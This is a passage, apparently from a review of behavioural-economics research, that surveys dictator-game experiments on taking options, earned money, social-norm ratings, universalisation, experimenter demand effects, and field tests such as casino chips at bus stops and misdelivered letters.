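These results alone can't show whether earning money makes people respect ownership or just makes them more reluctant to part with money they worked for. List's last treatment separates the two explanations, because the recipients had also worked for their money. Dictators earned $10 and recipients $5 for spending 30 minutes sorting and handling mail for a charity fundraiser. The dictators could then give or take up to $5.

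Earning the money almost eliminated giving, but it also reduced taking, so it did not simply make dictators greedier. Only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything, three gave something, and the other 31 (66 per cent) left the money where it was. Recipients lost $1.00 on average, compared with $2.48 when neither player had earned the money.

Inequality aversion doesn't easily explain why 31 dictators left the split at $10/$5. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that choice is optimal only when β is exactly 0.5. A nonlinear version can make it optimal for people with other values of β, but doesn't explain why two-thirds of the dictators would choose exactly that split, whereas respect for earnings does.

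The job paid dictators twice as much as recipients for the same work, so a dictator with strict views about equal pay could have handed over $2.50, but hardly any did. Cappelen and colleagues point out that people may reasonably disagree about what each player deserves in that situation. Views about what players deserve also explain why earning the money had so much effect in Maryland and so little in Denmark. List's players had earned the amounts they started with. The Danish players had earned 150 kroner each but started with 200 and 100, so a dictator who respected earnings had a reason to give 50 kroner back.

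Engel's pooled data show the same pattern. In the regression by Grech and colleagues that includes the taking option, dictators gave 17 percentage points less when they had earned the endowment and 13 points more when the recipient had earned it. Both estimates are highly statistically significant. Since secrecy has no clear effect in these data, earning the money probably contributed more than anonymity to the extreme result in Cherry and colleagues' experiment. But a regression across different studies can't rule out that the two together had an effect beyond their separate ones.

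### Taking instead of giving

In other experiments, the recipient starts with the money, but the possible outcomes are the same. The dictator decides how much of the recipient's $10 to take, instead of how much of their own $10 to give. Taking $7 or giving $3 leaves the dictator with $7 and the recipient with $3.

Researchers often discuss these experiments together with List's, but the two test different things. List added outcomes that were worse for the recipient than any in the ordinary game. These experiments keep the outcomes the same and change only the starting point and the description.

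Dictators leave recipients more when they have to take money than when they give it. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions. In studies that ran both versions, recipients got 27.5 per cent of the money when dictators gave and 35.5 per cent when dictators took, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Many of the studies were too small to detect an effect of that size, which may be why their results look mixed. Of the studies that compared the two versions, 14 found that dictators left significantly more when taking, 3 found that they left significantly less, and 16 found no significant difference.

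Dictators may dislike taking more than they dislike failing to give. They may also be reluctant to lose money they already hold, or prefer to leave things as they are. All three explanations predict the same result, but other evidence supports the first. In a 2018 experiment that Flage describes, a large majority of dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with the same possible payoffs, and they were willing to give up a substantial part of their endowment to avoid taking.

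The wording of the instructions seems to matter less than how the money is divided at the start. Flage found no significant difference between instructions that used "give" and "take" and those that used neutral words such as "transfer". In Bardsley's third experiment, dictators started from the same point in both versions, and the 29 participants behaved much the same in each.

The gap was larger when players had earned the money, by more than half a standard deviation. However, these studies changed both the description and who had earned the money, from the dictator in the giving version to the recipient in the taking version. People who respect earnings would treat recipients better in the taking version even if they had no objection to taking itself.

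### Can warm glow explain the taking option?

Korenok and colleagues noticed that warm glow could account for List's result if dictators see not taking as a form of giving. A dictator who could take all of the recipient's $5 but takes only $2 might feel they have given $3. As VCU News' *The dictator games* (2014) explains, a taking option raises the maximum the dictator could end up with, so a dictator who thinks in terms of the possible payoffs should keep more and leave the recipient with less.

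In List's game, the pure warm-glow giver from the earlier example still gives two-ninths of what they could keep. The "gift" is now everything the recipient ends up with above the lowest amount the dictator could have left them.

| Most the dictator can take | Most the dictator can keep | "Gift" | Recipient ends with | Actual transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $2.22 | $7.22 | gives $2.22 |
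| $1 | $11 | $2.44 | $6.44 | gives $1.44 |
| $5 | $15 | $3.33 | $3.33 | takes $1.67 |

The same person gives in the first two games and takes in the third, even though their taste for giving hasn't changed. Mild warm glow therefore explains List's finding that some givers become takers.

Warm glow explains the effect of small taking options less well. If dictators can take $1 more, the amount they hand over should fall by no more than $1, because they use part of the extra dollar to increase their "gift". In Botswana, the average transfer fell by 1.89 pula when dictators could take 1 pula. Sampling error could account for the excess, since the estimated drop has a standard error of about 0.55 pula. List's average fell by $1.00 according to his own table, which is the most that warm glow could produce, or by $1.24 according to Drouvelis.

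Korenok and colleagues directly tested the assumption that not taking feels the same as giving. They ran games with the same possible final payoffs but different starting points, so that dictators had to take more in some games than in others to reach a given outcome. Recipients tended to earn more when dictators had to take more. If the assumption were right, the starting point wouldn't have mattered. Korenok and colleagues describe this as a "cold prickle" of taking that is stronger than the warm glow of giving, and agree with List that existing models of social preferences don't explain the data.

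The cold prickle explains why many dictators refuse to take, but not why the option to take reduces giving. A person who dislikes taking and was happy to give $2 could still give $2. Something about the taking option must also make a gift seem less necessary.

### Preferences that depend on the options

The results show that a fixed ranking of final payoffs can't fully explain dictator giving. Selfishness, pure altruism, inequality aversion, and Charness and Rabin's concern for the total payoff and the poorest person all assume such a ranking. Adding parameters to these models wouldn't help, because the ranking itself would have to change when a new option appeared. But people may still care about payoffs as well as something else. Around a third of the Danish dictators gave money even when they could have taken 100 kroner, and concern for the recipient is a natural explanation for at least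 some of them.

One way to fix the theories is to let the ranking depend on a reference point that changes with the options. The usual consistency rule in economics, which Amartya Sen called property alpha, is that an option chosen from a large set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. *Rational Choice in Games with Externalities and Contractions* (Cox, Sadiraj and Tang, 2019) extended this rule to include moral reference points. *Morally Monotonic Choice in Public Good Games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Tang, 2022) requires these reference points to be observable, so a theorist can't choose whichever one fits the results.

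Their papers deal with public good games, in which members of a group pay into a common fund or withdraw from it. These games raise a similar problem, since people behave differently when contributing than when withdrawing, even if the possible payoffs are the same. In List's game, a natural reference point would be the least the recipient could end up with. A $1 taking option lowers this from $5 to $4, so leaving the recipient with their original $5 begins to look generous. To fit the evidence on taking games as well, the reference point would also have to depend on who held the money at the start.

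Andreoni and Bernheim's theory of social image can account for the effect of the taking option more directly. In the ordinary game, dictators who give nothing look like the most selfish people, but when others are taking money, giving nothing distinguishes them from the most selfish. The theory has more trouble explaining why giving also fell in the Danish experiment, which was double-blind. Dictators there would have to be responding to a largely imaginary audience or trying to preserve their own opinion of themselves.

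List favors the explanation that the available options change the social norm, and so change what dictators think they ought to do. This could explain the drop in giving, the reluctance to take and the respect for earned money. But it could explain almost any result unless researchers can measure what people consider appropriate separately from how much they give.

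## Social norms about what is appropriate to give

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber measure what people consider appropriate without looking at how much they give. They define a social norm as a shared judgement about what people should or shouldn't do. Psychologists call this an injunctive norm, as opposed to a descriptive norm, which is what people usually do. The judgement applies to actions rather than outcomes, so one action can be more acceptable than another even if both leave everyone with the same money.

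If an action a pays the dictator π(a), the dictator's utility is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ·N(a).

V is the value of the money, and N(a) is the social appropriateness of the action, from −1 to 1. The weight γ measures how much the dictator cares about acting appropriately, and is zero for a selfish dictator.

Suppose a dictator has $10, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to them, and γ is 4. The ratings below come from Krupka and Weber's participants.

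| Action | Dictator's money | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play and keep everything | $10 | −0.80 | 6.80 |
| Play and split evenly | $5 | 0.87 | 8.48 |
| Leave with $10, recipient never hears of the game | $10 | −0.07 | 9.72 |

This dictator gives $5 in the ordinary game but nothing when allowed to leave. Leaving produces the same payoffs as keeping everything, and the dictator cares about norms just as much in both games. The behaviour changes because people consider leaving much less inappropriate than keeping everything.

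### Paying people to report the shared view

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan to rate actions in games they did not play themselves. Each participant read about a choice facing "Individual A" and rated every available action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The scale had no neutral category, since participants might have agreed on it simply because it was in the middle.

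At the end of the session, the experimenters drew one action at random. Participants whose rating of it matched the most common one in their session earned an extra $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan. So even someone who privately saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money did best to rate it very inappropriate if they expected that to be the most common rating. Capraro and Perc note in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) that researchers can't reward people for reporting their private opinions honestly, because there is nothing to check the answers against.

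Participants could all have earned the bonus by ticking the same box every time, but they couldn't talk to each other, so they needed an obvious answer to agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a common culture makes some answers stand out in such games. If people share a norm, it should stand out here.

About half the participants rated the standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10. The rest rated a version in which both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible final splits are identical. Krupka and Weber scored the four answers as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1 and took the average:

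| Final split (dictator / recipient) | Standard game | Both start with $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 / $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 / $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 / $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 / $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0 / $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Participants rated taking money as less appropriate than failing to give it, and the difference is largest for splits between $9/$1 and $6/$4. The ratings also help explain why so many dictators give exactly half. In the standard game, each of the first four dollars raises the rating by 0.16 to 0.30, but the fifth raises it by 0.73. Giving more than half costs more money and lowers the rating again. Participants disagreed most about giving everything away, which 43 per cent called very appropriate and 26 per cent very inappropriate.

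### Do the ratings predict what dictators do?

Krupka and Weber used these ratings to make two predictions about the version where both players start with $5. First, more dictators should leave an even split than in the standard game, because every more selfish action is rated less appropriate. Second, among the dictators who want more than half, a larger share should take everything, because taking less improves the rating by a smaller amount than in the standard game.

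Krupka and Weber tested the predictions on 106 other students at Carnegie Mellon University, using a double-blind procedure. Recipients got $2.46 on average in the standard game and $3.11 in the other version. The predicted figures in the table come from applying Krupka and Weber's choice formula to their ratings and estimated weights. In this formula, actions with higher utility are more likely but never certain.

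| Recipient ends with | Standard, actual | Standard, predicted | Both start with $5, actual | Both start with $5, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the main changes but less than half of their size. The evidence for the second prediction is also weak. In each version, 16 dictators left the recipient with nothing. They made up 40 per cent of those who kept more than half in the standard game and 52 per cent in the other. Krupka and Weber report that this difference is significant (p = 0.03) in a regression that accounts for class size and session, but a simple comparison of the two percentages is not close to significant.

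From the estimated weights, Krupka and Weber calculated that a typical dictator would pay $5.66 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one. Without its random element, however, their formula would have the same problem as Fehr and Schmidt's. If every dollar is worth the same, it would predict that every dictator in the standard game either keeps everything or gives half, depending on whether they would pay less or more than about $6 to take the very appropriate action instead.

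### Applying the ratings to earlier experiments

The participants also rated actions from earlier experiments that had produced surprising results. In List's game, they rated giving nothing at −0.75 when dictators could only give, but at −0.26 when dictators could also take $1. They also rated small gifts as more acceptable when taking was possible. This fits List's explanation for why giving fell, and it explains why even people who had no wish to take anything gave less.

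Krupka and Weber then combined the weights from their Carnegie Mellon experiment with the new ratings to predict behaviour in List's game and in the exit game of Lazear, Malmendier and Weber. The predictions captured the main changes in both. The same approach predicted that many dictators in the hidden-information game would choose not to see the recipient's payoffs, and that fair choices would become less common as a result.

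Dictators would give up an estimated $5.68 to act appropriately in the exit game, almost the same as at Carnegie Mellon, but only $2.67 in List's game. The differences between experiments are not statistically significant, and Krupka and Weber's pooled estimate is $4.95. Still, List's dictators had $5 to divide and the others had $10, so the estimate was a little over half the sum in each case. A fixed dollar amount would be implausible anyway, because someone who would give up at most $5 to act appropriately would keep all of $1,000, whereas the real-money experiments that Larney and colleagues collected suggest that the share given falls only modestly as the stakes rise. Krupka and Weber accept that much higher stakes would probably need different weights.

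### Is it really a norm?

In the standard game, 83 per cent of participants called the even split very appropriate, but only 15 per cent of dictators chose it, so participants were probably not rating actions by guessing what dictators usually do. Krupka and Weber also describe a study of tipping and punctuality in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country. The students seem to have been reporting the norms of the group they had to match, as the method requires.

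Dictators might still skew their ratings to excuse their own choices. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton tested this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (2014) with 114 students at Maastricht University. Two-thirds of them played a dictator game over €10 and then rated the possible actions, while the rest only rated them. Dictators and recipients earned money for matching the ratings of others in the same role.

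| Rated by | Keep everything | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators | −0.86 | 0.84 |
| Recipients | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| People who had not played | −0.81 | 0.82 |

The groups did not differ significantly on any action, though with 38 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences. Private opinions seem to change more easily. Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval, in which people who had acted against their own earlier judgement of what was fair later changed that judgement to fit what they had done.

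The norm also extends beyond students. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) gave the rating task to 1,153 people from a representative British sample, and the even split again had the highest average rating. It also rated highest when the dictator had delegated the decision to a language model, but people rated eight of the eleven possible splits, including the even one, as less appropriate than when the dictator made the decision.

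### People who follow pointless rules

If dictators give because they respect norms, those who follow rules in general should give more. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested this in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016). They measured rule-following with a task in which participants guide a figure past red traffic lights on a screen. Participants are told that the rule is to wait for green, but they lose money by waiting and face no penalty for going through on red.

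The more people followed a rule to wait at an imaginary traffic light, the more they gave in the dictator game and contributed in a public good game, according to Capraro, Halpern and Perc's review, *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022). Waiting at the light helps nobody, so altruism and inequality aversion don't explain why people do it. Those who followed the rule more also tended to demand larger offers in the ultimatum game. Demanding more makes sense if they wanted others to respect the norm too, but would be odd if they were just unusually kind.

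A participant who waits at the light may be doing what the experimenter seems to want, and may give money for the same reason. The correlation would then reflect an experimenter demand effect as well as respect for norms. In *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) replaced the traffic lights with a simpler choice between two actions, one of which costs money. This task is easier to use elsewhere, but participants could still be trying to please the experimenter.

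### The wording of the instructions

A norm can depend on what an action is called. Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo ran an experiment that gave the same choices six different labels. Participants were less likely to make the altruistic choice when the label was "boost" than when it was "donate" (described in Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024, *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*).

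Capraro and colleagues then looked for a general pattern in 61 sets of dictator game instructions from 12 papers. They asked the language model GPT-4 to estimate how people in the country concerned would rate keeping everything, giving half and giving everything, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The average scores were 2.60, 5.23 and 5.37, respectively. Within each paper, they checked whether generous choices were more common when the generous actions scored further above keeping everything.

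They were, with a pooled effect of 0.08 (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.13). If the effect refers to the proportion of people who chose generously, each extra point on the scale goes with about eight more generous people per hundred. The result held when the researchers changed the question they put to GPT-4.

But the scores partly reflect the action itself as well as emotional tone, because some of the instructions differed in whether dictators gave or took money. The model may also have been trained on the published results of some of these experiments. And it did not distinguish "boost" from "donate", giving the actions identical scores under both labels. Flage's finding that neutral words produced much the same behaviour as "give" and "take" is another reason to expect small changes in vocabulary to have little effect.

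Explicitly moral words may matter more. *Language matters* (Kuang and Bicchieri, 2024) reports two studies with 2,903 people in which compliance depended on which normative expression a message used. Researchers had often treated "should", "appropriate" and "approved" as interchangeable.

### Can norms explain anything?

Krupka and Weber's method partly answers the objection that norms can explain almost any result. People who don't play the game rate how appropriate each choice is, so their ratings could contradict what players do.

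They partly did in a large experiment with 850 people at the University of Nottingham, reported in *The importance of peers for compliance with norms of fair sharing* (Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo, 2017). In one treatment, two dictators with £12 each could give up to £4 to the same recipient, and the second dictator saw what the first had given. In another, there was only one dictator, and the recipient first received a random amount between £0 and £4.

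The ratings for a gift of £2 moved in opposite directions:

| Recipient already has | From another dictator | From chance |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| £4 | −0.36 | 0.28 |

A modest gift looks mean if another dictator has been generous, but kind if the recipient has already been lucky. If dictators follow these norms, they should give more after a generous dictator and less after a lucky draw. They did give about 31 pence less for each extra pound the recipient had from a lucky draw, but the other dictator's gift had no effect on average. Gächter and colleagues also ran versions in which dictators could take money. As in Krupka and Weber's study, raters judged taking more harshly than failing to give. Unlike in that study, recipients ended up with about the same amount whether or not dictators could take.

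The successful prediction only weakly supports the norm account, since altruists and people who dislike inequality would also give less to a richer recipient. The prediction about the other dictator was a better test, and it failed. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about the norm and differed in their willingness to follow it. Some dictators did give more after a generous gift, while others gave less. This explanation may well be right, but an account that allows each person a different norm is much harder to refute.

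Some theorists try to limit this freedom by working out the norm in advance. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2023), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, derive it from the set of available outcomes. This can explain why an option to take money matters, since it adds an outcome. But a norm that depended only on the available outcomes would be the same in both of Krupka and Weber's versions of the game, whereas their participants rated the same splits differently in the two versions.

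### Cause or rationalisation

Krupka and Weber's ratings can't be excuses dictators made for their own choices, because other people did the rating. But the ratings could still correlate with behaviour even if norms don't cause it. For example, raters and dictators might both dislike taking, and the raters might express that dislike as a norm.

Behaviour can also shape norms. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, found in six studies with 2,671 people that learning how common a behaviour is changes what people think they ought to do. If most people keep more when they can take money from the other player, keeping more may come to seem acceptable.

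The best test of whether norms cause giving is to change the norm and see whether giving changes too. In the Nottingham experiment, the first dictator's gift changed the ratings but not average giving, which counts against a simple causal effect. Kuang and Bicchieri's messages affected compliance, though people may comply with a message because they think the sender wants them to. The evidence that norms predict behaviour across different games is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause it. Norms may also affect giving through social image, since an audience needs a standard for judging a gift.

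### What if everyone did the same?

Another approach assumes, without measuring norms, that people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Economists call this idea universalisation and trace it to Immanuel Kant. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) combines it with Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, and gives it a weight κ between 0 and 1.

Imagine a dictator who could just as easily have been the recipient. If everyone gave x out of E, this person would have E − x in one role and x in the other. Leaving out α and β, the dictator maximises

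(1 − κ)·v(E − x) + κ·[v(E − x) + v(x)] = v(E − x) + κ·v(x),

where v is the value of money. If v is the natural logarithm, this is the same formula as for the altruist who gave $2 out of $10, with κ in place of the weight on the recipient's money. A dictator with a κ of one quarter also gives $2. The ordinary dictator game therefore can't tell someone who cares about the recipient from someone who asks what would happen if everyone did the same.

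Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated the weights from other games, using data that van Leeuwen and Alger had collected at Tilburg University. They sorted 96 people into three types and predicted what each would give as a dictator:

| Share of people | α | β | κ | Predicted gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% |

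All three types put some weight on universalisation. The last group gives nothing because its β is negative, which means that these people enjoy being ahead. The average gift predicted from separate estimates for each person was about 16 per cent, well below the 28 per cent in Engel's data, and the researchers treat the exercise as qualitative. A model without universalisation predicted similar gifts, so universalisation adds more to their explanation of the ultimatum game than of the dictator game.

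Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite a proof that models of norm-following can be rewritten as models of universalisation, and evidence that people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. In *On Injunctive Norms*, Juan-Bartroli (2024) uses universalisation to calculate how appropriate an action is, without any data on expectations, preferences or behaviour. This makes the theory easier to refute than one that needs new ratings for every game.

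In its simplest form, though, universalisation considers only payoffs, and it doesn't match the ratings people give. If everyone kept everything, one player in each pair would have $10 and the other nothing, and the same would be true if everyone gave everything away. The two actions should therefore be equally appropriate, but Krupka and Weber's participants rated keeping everything −0.80 and giving everything away 0.18. Leaving quietly with $10 should be as bad as staying and keeping it, but they rated it far less harshly. Niszczota and Antoniou's British participants also judged the same splits differently depending on whether a person or a language model had chosen them.

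## Giving outside the laboratory, and what the game measures

Anyone can put $2 in an envelope and post it to a stranger, but hardly anyone does. This puzzled Nicholas Bardsley and List, because students around the world have sent cash to anonymous strangers in experiments, sometimes without knowing whether the recipient existed. List argues that the situation prompts the gift. In the laboratory, an authority figure who has just handed people money asks whether they would like to share it with someone who got less. List compares this to a passer-by who happens upon an old lady trying to cross the street and so feels responsible for her.

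The comparison with posted cash is a little unfair because dictators are sharing a windfall, the recipient has already been picked, and the experimenter delivers the money. People who want to help strangers with their own money also have better options than posting it to a random address, such as giving to a charity. The fact that people don't post cash to strangers therefore doesn't prove that they are indifferent to them, but it is a good reason to ask how much of the giving in the game depends on the laboratory.

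### What is special about a laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that five things besides money affect what people do in experiments: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. They write a person's utility from an action a as

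U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the value of the money the action brings, and M is the moral gain or loss from the action. The variable v is the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is the amount of scrutiny.

Suppose a person doesn't feel bad about splitting $10 evenly, but keeping it all feels as bad as losing $3 when no one is watching and $6 when an experimenter is. In private, keeping everything is worth $10 − $3 = $7 and an even split is worth $5, so this person keeps the money. In the laboratory, with the experimenter watching, keeping everything is worth $4, so the same person gives half. An observer who saw only the laboratory choice would overestimate how much this person gives elsewhere.

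Levitt and List's main evidence comes from List's 2006 experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was recording their behaviour. There, a higher price had little effect on quality, unless buyers could have the card graded and might come back. Levitt and List also cite a British fruit farm where each worker's effort reduced the others' pay. Workers picked less to protect their colleagues' pay, but only when those colleagues could see how much they picked.

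Neither example is a dictator game, and a dealer at a card show may think ordinary business calls for less generosity than an experiment does. Levitt and List accept that people have social preferences, but argue that these preferences matter less in many everyday settings than laboratory results suggest.

The article drew several replies. Armin Falk and James Heckman (2009) defended laboratory experiments as a major source of knowledge in the social sciences. Colin Camerer criticized the article and defended how well laboratory results hold up outside the laboratory. Both sides face the problem that field settings nearly always differ from the laboratory in more than scrutiny, so a mismatch in results doesn't show that scrutiny caused it.

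### Giving to please the experimenter

An experimenter demand effect occurs when participants change their behaviour because of what they think the experimenter expects. In 2010, Daniel Zizzo discussed several sources of such effects, including social pressure from the experimenter and cues about what behaviour is appropriate. Both could easily arise in the dictator game, where a student who receives $10 along with instructions for giving it away may reasonably conclude that the experiment is about giving.

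Bardsley argued from his experiments with taking options that this explains much of what dictators do. In his view, people who seem generous in the ordinary game may simply be trying to be good participants, which would make their gifts an artefact of the experiment. Dictators give less when they can take, which fits his account. But the research on norms shows that the same drop could occur if people followed their own sense of what is appropriate and didn't care what the experimenter wants.

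Hiding choices more thoroughly might separate the two, since there is less point in trying to please someone who can't know what you did. Franzen and Pointner (2013), in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, report that giving almost disappeared in their earlier experiment with a randomised response technique, which lets chance determine some of the answers so that nobody can infer a person's real choice from their answer. But secrecy can create its own demand effect. George Loewenstein suggested in 1999 that dictators in Hoffman's double-blind experiments may have taken the elaborate precautions as a sign that the experimenters expected them to be selfish.

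De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, addressed this problem by deliberately telling participants what the experimenters wanted and measuring how far behaviour moved. If the unintended hints in an ordinary experiment are weaker than these deliberate ones, behaviour without any hints should lie between what people do when asked for more and what they do when asked for less.

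They applied the method to eleven tasks with about 19,000 online participants. In the dictator game, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk divided $1. Some read that the researchers expected participants to give either more or less than they normally would. Others read a stronger message, that they would be doing the researchers a favour if they gave more, or if they gave less.

| Message | Average gift if the message favoured more | No message | Average gift if the message favoured less |
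|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers expected | 38.2% | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| What would do them a favour | 43.4% | 28.2% | 25.1% |

The two rows come from separate experiments with 758 and 770 dictators. The weaker messages moved giving by about six percentage points, or 0.24 standard deviations, and the whole effect came from the message that favoured giving more. The stronger messages moved giving by 18 points, or 0.69 standard deviations. Both effects are larger than the averages across all eleven tasks, 0.13 and 0.6 standard deviations, so dictators seem to be somewhat more suggestible than most participants.

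In another experiment, de Quidt and colleagues had people play the dictator game or an investment game twice, first without a message and then with one of the stronger ones. About 65 per cent changed their choice in the direction the researchers had asked for, 30 per cent didn't change it, and 5 per cent changed it in the opposite direction. This suggests that most participants are willing to please an experimenter who tells them what to do.

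Even so, dictators asked to give less as a favour still gave a quarter of the money. If unintended hints are weaker than an explicit request, a wish to please the experimenter can't explain most of the giving in this experiment. De Quidt and colleagues also compared their results with four experiments that tested double-blind procedures and one in Sierra Leone that tested the effect of having a white foreigner present. Those changes altered giving by about 21 per cent on average, compared with 17 per cent for the weaker messages and 42 per cent for the stronger ones.

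However, the method deals with only part of Bardsley's objection. It changes what people believe the researchers want, but they are still in an experiment where they can only keep the money or give it away. Someone who thinks it would be shabby to keep everything in that situation will probably still think so after reading that a smaller gift would be a favour. The researchers also asked people to give less than they "normally would", which invites them to reduce their usual gift rather than give nothing. To find out what people do when they don't know they are in an experiment, researchers have to leave the laboratory.

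### Casino chips at a bus stop

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) ran a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. Robert Kurzban describes the set-up in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*. One of the researchers' two accomplices stood near the stop, talking on the phone. The other approached someone waiting alone, claimed to be late for a ride to the airport, and offered them $20 in casino chips. AcaWiki's *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* explains that the story was believable because the chips are useless outside Las Vegas, so a person leaving the city might well give them away.

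The person at the bus stop could now share the chips with the accomplice on the phone, but almost nobody did. Winking and Mizer also told some people at bus stops near a casino that they were taking part in a study. These people received $20 in chips and two envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE", according to the passage quoted in LessWrong's *are all dictator game results artifacts*. They were far more likely to share than the people who hadn't been told about the study.

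List's account predicts this result, but knowing about the study was not the only difference between the groups. Guido Biele, in a comment on the blog Decision Science News, pointed out that the option to share is much more explicit in a laboratory, where the recipient is introduced as another person who turned up for the experiment. At the bus stop, the other person was a stranger, and a participant might never have thought of splitting the chips with them. An envelope marked "GIVE" makes the idea hard to miss. The experiment therefore shows that a windfall doesn't by itself lead people to share with whoever is standing nearby, but it can't show how many would have shared if somebody had clearly raised the possibility without mentioning a study.

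### Letters that reach the wrong address

People are much kinder to strangers whose post they receive by mistake. Stoop (2014), in *From the lab to the field*, used misdelivered post to compare the laboratory with ordinary life one step at a time. Every participant received a transparent envelope containing two €5 notes and a card thanking a volunteer at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The envelope was stamped and addressed to the volunteer, and the participant could post it or keep the money.

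There were four groups of 40 people:

| Participants | Where they decided | Knew it was an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Laboratory | Yes |
| Residents of Tilburg | Laboratory | Yes |
| Residents of Tilburg | At home | Yes |
| Residents of Tilburg | At home | No |

In the last group, the envelope turned up in the letterbox, already postmarked, as if the postal service had delivered it to the wrong house. Stoop otherwise kept the conditions as similar as possible. Nobody received a fee for taking part, everyone had to go to the trouble of posting the envelope, and the experimenter couldn't tell who had returned which one. Stoop also posted 148 test envelopes to check whether mail was going missing, and all but two arrived.

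About half of the envelopes came back in every group, and the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.51). Being a student, being in the laboratory and knowing about the experiment did not seem to matter. However, with 40 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a drop from 50 to about 20 per cent. Stoop calculates that detecting a difference of five percentage points would take 1,296 people per group.

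Levitt and List suspected that people who sign up for experiments are unusually cooperative. Stoop's comparison also bears on this concern, because people in the first three groups had agreed to take part in an experiment, while nobody had asked those in the last group. Dealers who had turned down List's laboratory experiment were less generous at the card show than those who had accepted, but the difference was too imprecise to be sure of. Stoop cites four other studies, of students, truck drivers and the Dutch public, that found no link between volunteering and generosity.

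The results from Las Vegas and Tilburg don't necessarily contradict each other, because people in the two experiments faced different choices. In Las Vegas, the chips belonged to the person at the bus stop, who had no obligation to share them. The money in Tilburg belonged to the volunteer named on the envelope, so keeping it was close to theft. Dictators in the laboratory also leave recipients with more when keeping money means taking it from them. Stoop's experiment is therefore good evidence that people respect a stranger's property when they believe nobody is watching, but weaker evidence about whether they would give away their own.

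### The same people inside and outside

We can't tell from group averages whether the people who give in the laboratory are the ones who behave well elsewhere. To find out, Franzen and Pointner sent misdirected letters to people who had already played a double-blind dictator game. Each letter appeared to come from a grandmother congratulating her grandson on his school grades. It contained the same amount that the person had divided in the game, €10 in Cologne or 20 Swiss francs in Bern. The researchers altered the address slightly and delivered the letters themselves so that the postal service wouldn't spot the mistake.

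| | Cologne | Bern | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between game and letter | 4 to 5 weeks | 2 years | |
| People | 27 | 75 | 102 |
| Returned the letter, among those who gave something | 61% | 75% | 72% |
| Returned the letter, among those who gave nothing | 33% | 58% | 50% |

People who had given something were more likely to return the letter (p = 0.04 in the combined data). The correlation was 0.2, so whether someone gave explains about 4 per cent of the variation in who returned the letter. About half the participants were generous both times and 14 per cent were selfish both times. The rest, about a third, were generous in one situation but not the other.

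Franzen and Pointner consider this a reasonably good result, given how much the two decisions differ. Returning a letter takes more effort than giving in the laboratory, but the addressee also has a much stronger claim to the money. A single yes-or-no decision is also a poor measure of character, so two such decisions would correlate only weakly even if a stable trait influenced both.

The experiment also provides indirect evidence about stability over time. The correlation was 0.26 after a few weeks in Cologne and 0.16 after two years in Bern. The difference is not significant, but with 27 people in Cologne, the experiment could easily have missed a decline. Whatever makes some people more likely both to give and to return a letter seems to last, at least in part. But the participants played the dictator game only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would have given the same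 amount two years later.

Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier (2008) found a stronger link when the two decisions were more alike. Each semester, the University of Zurich asks its students whether they want to donate about 12 francs to a fund for students in need. Benz and Meier gave students the same amount in class and asked how much they would donate to that fund or a similar one. Franzen and Pointner report correlations of 0.25 to 0.4 between what students did in class and how they responded to the university's request. They also note that the students may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and tried to be consistent, and that classmates could easily discuss their choices afterwards.

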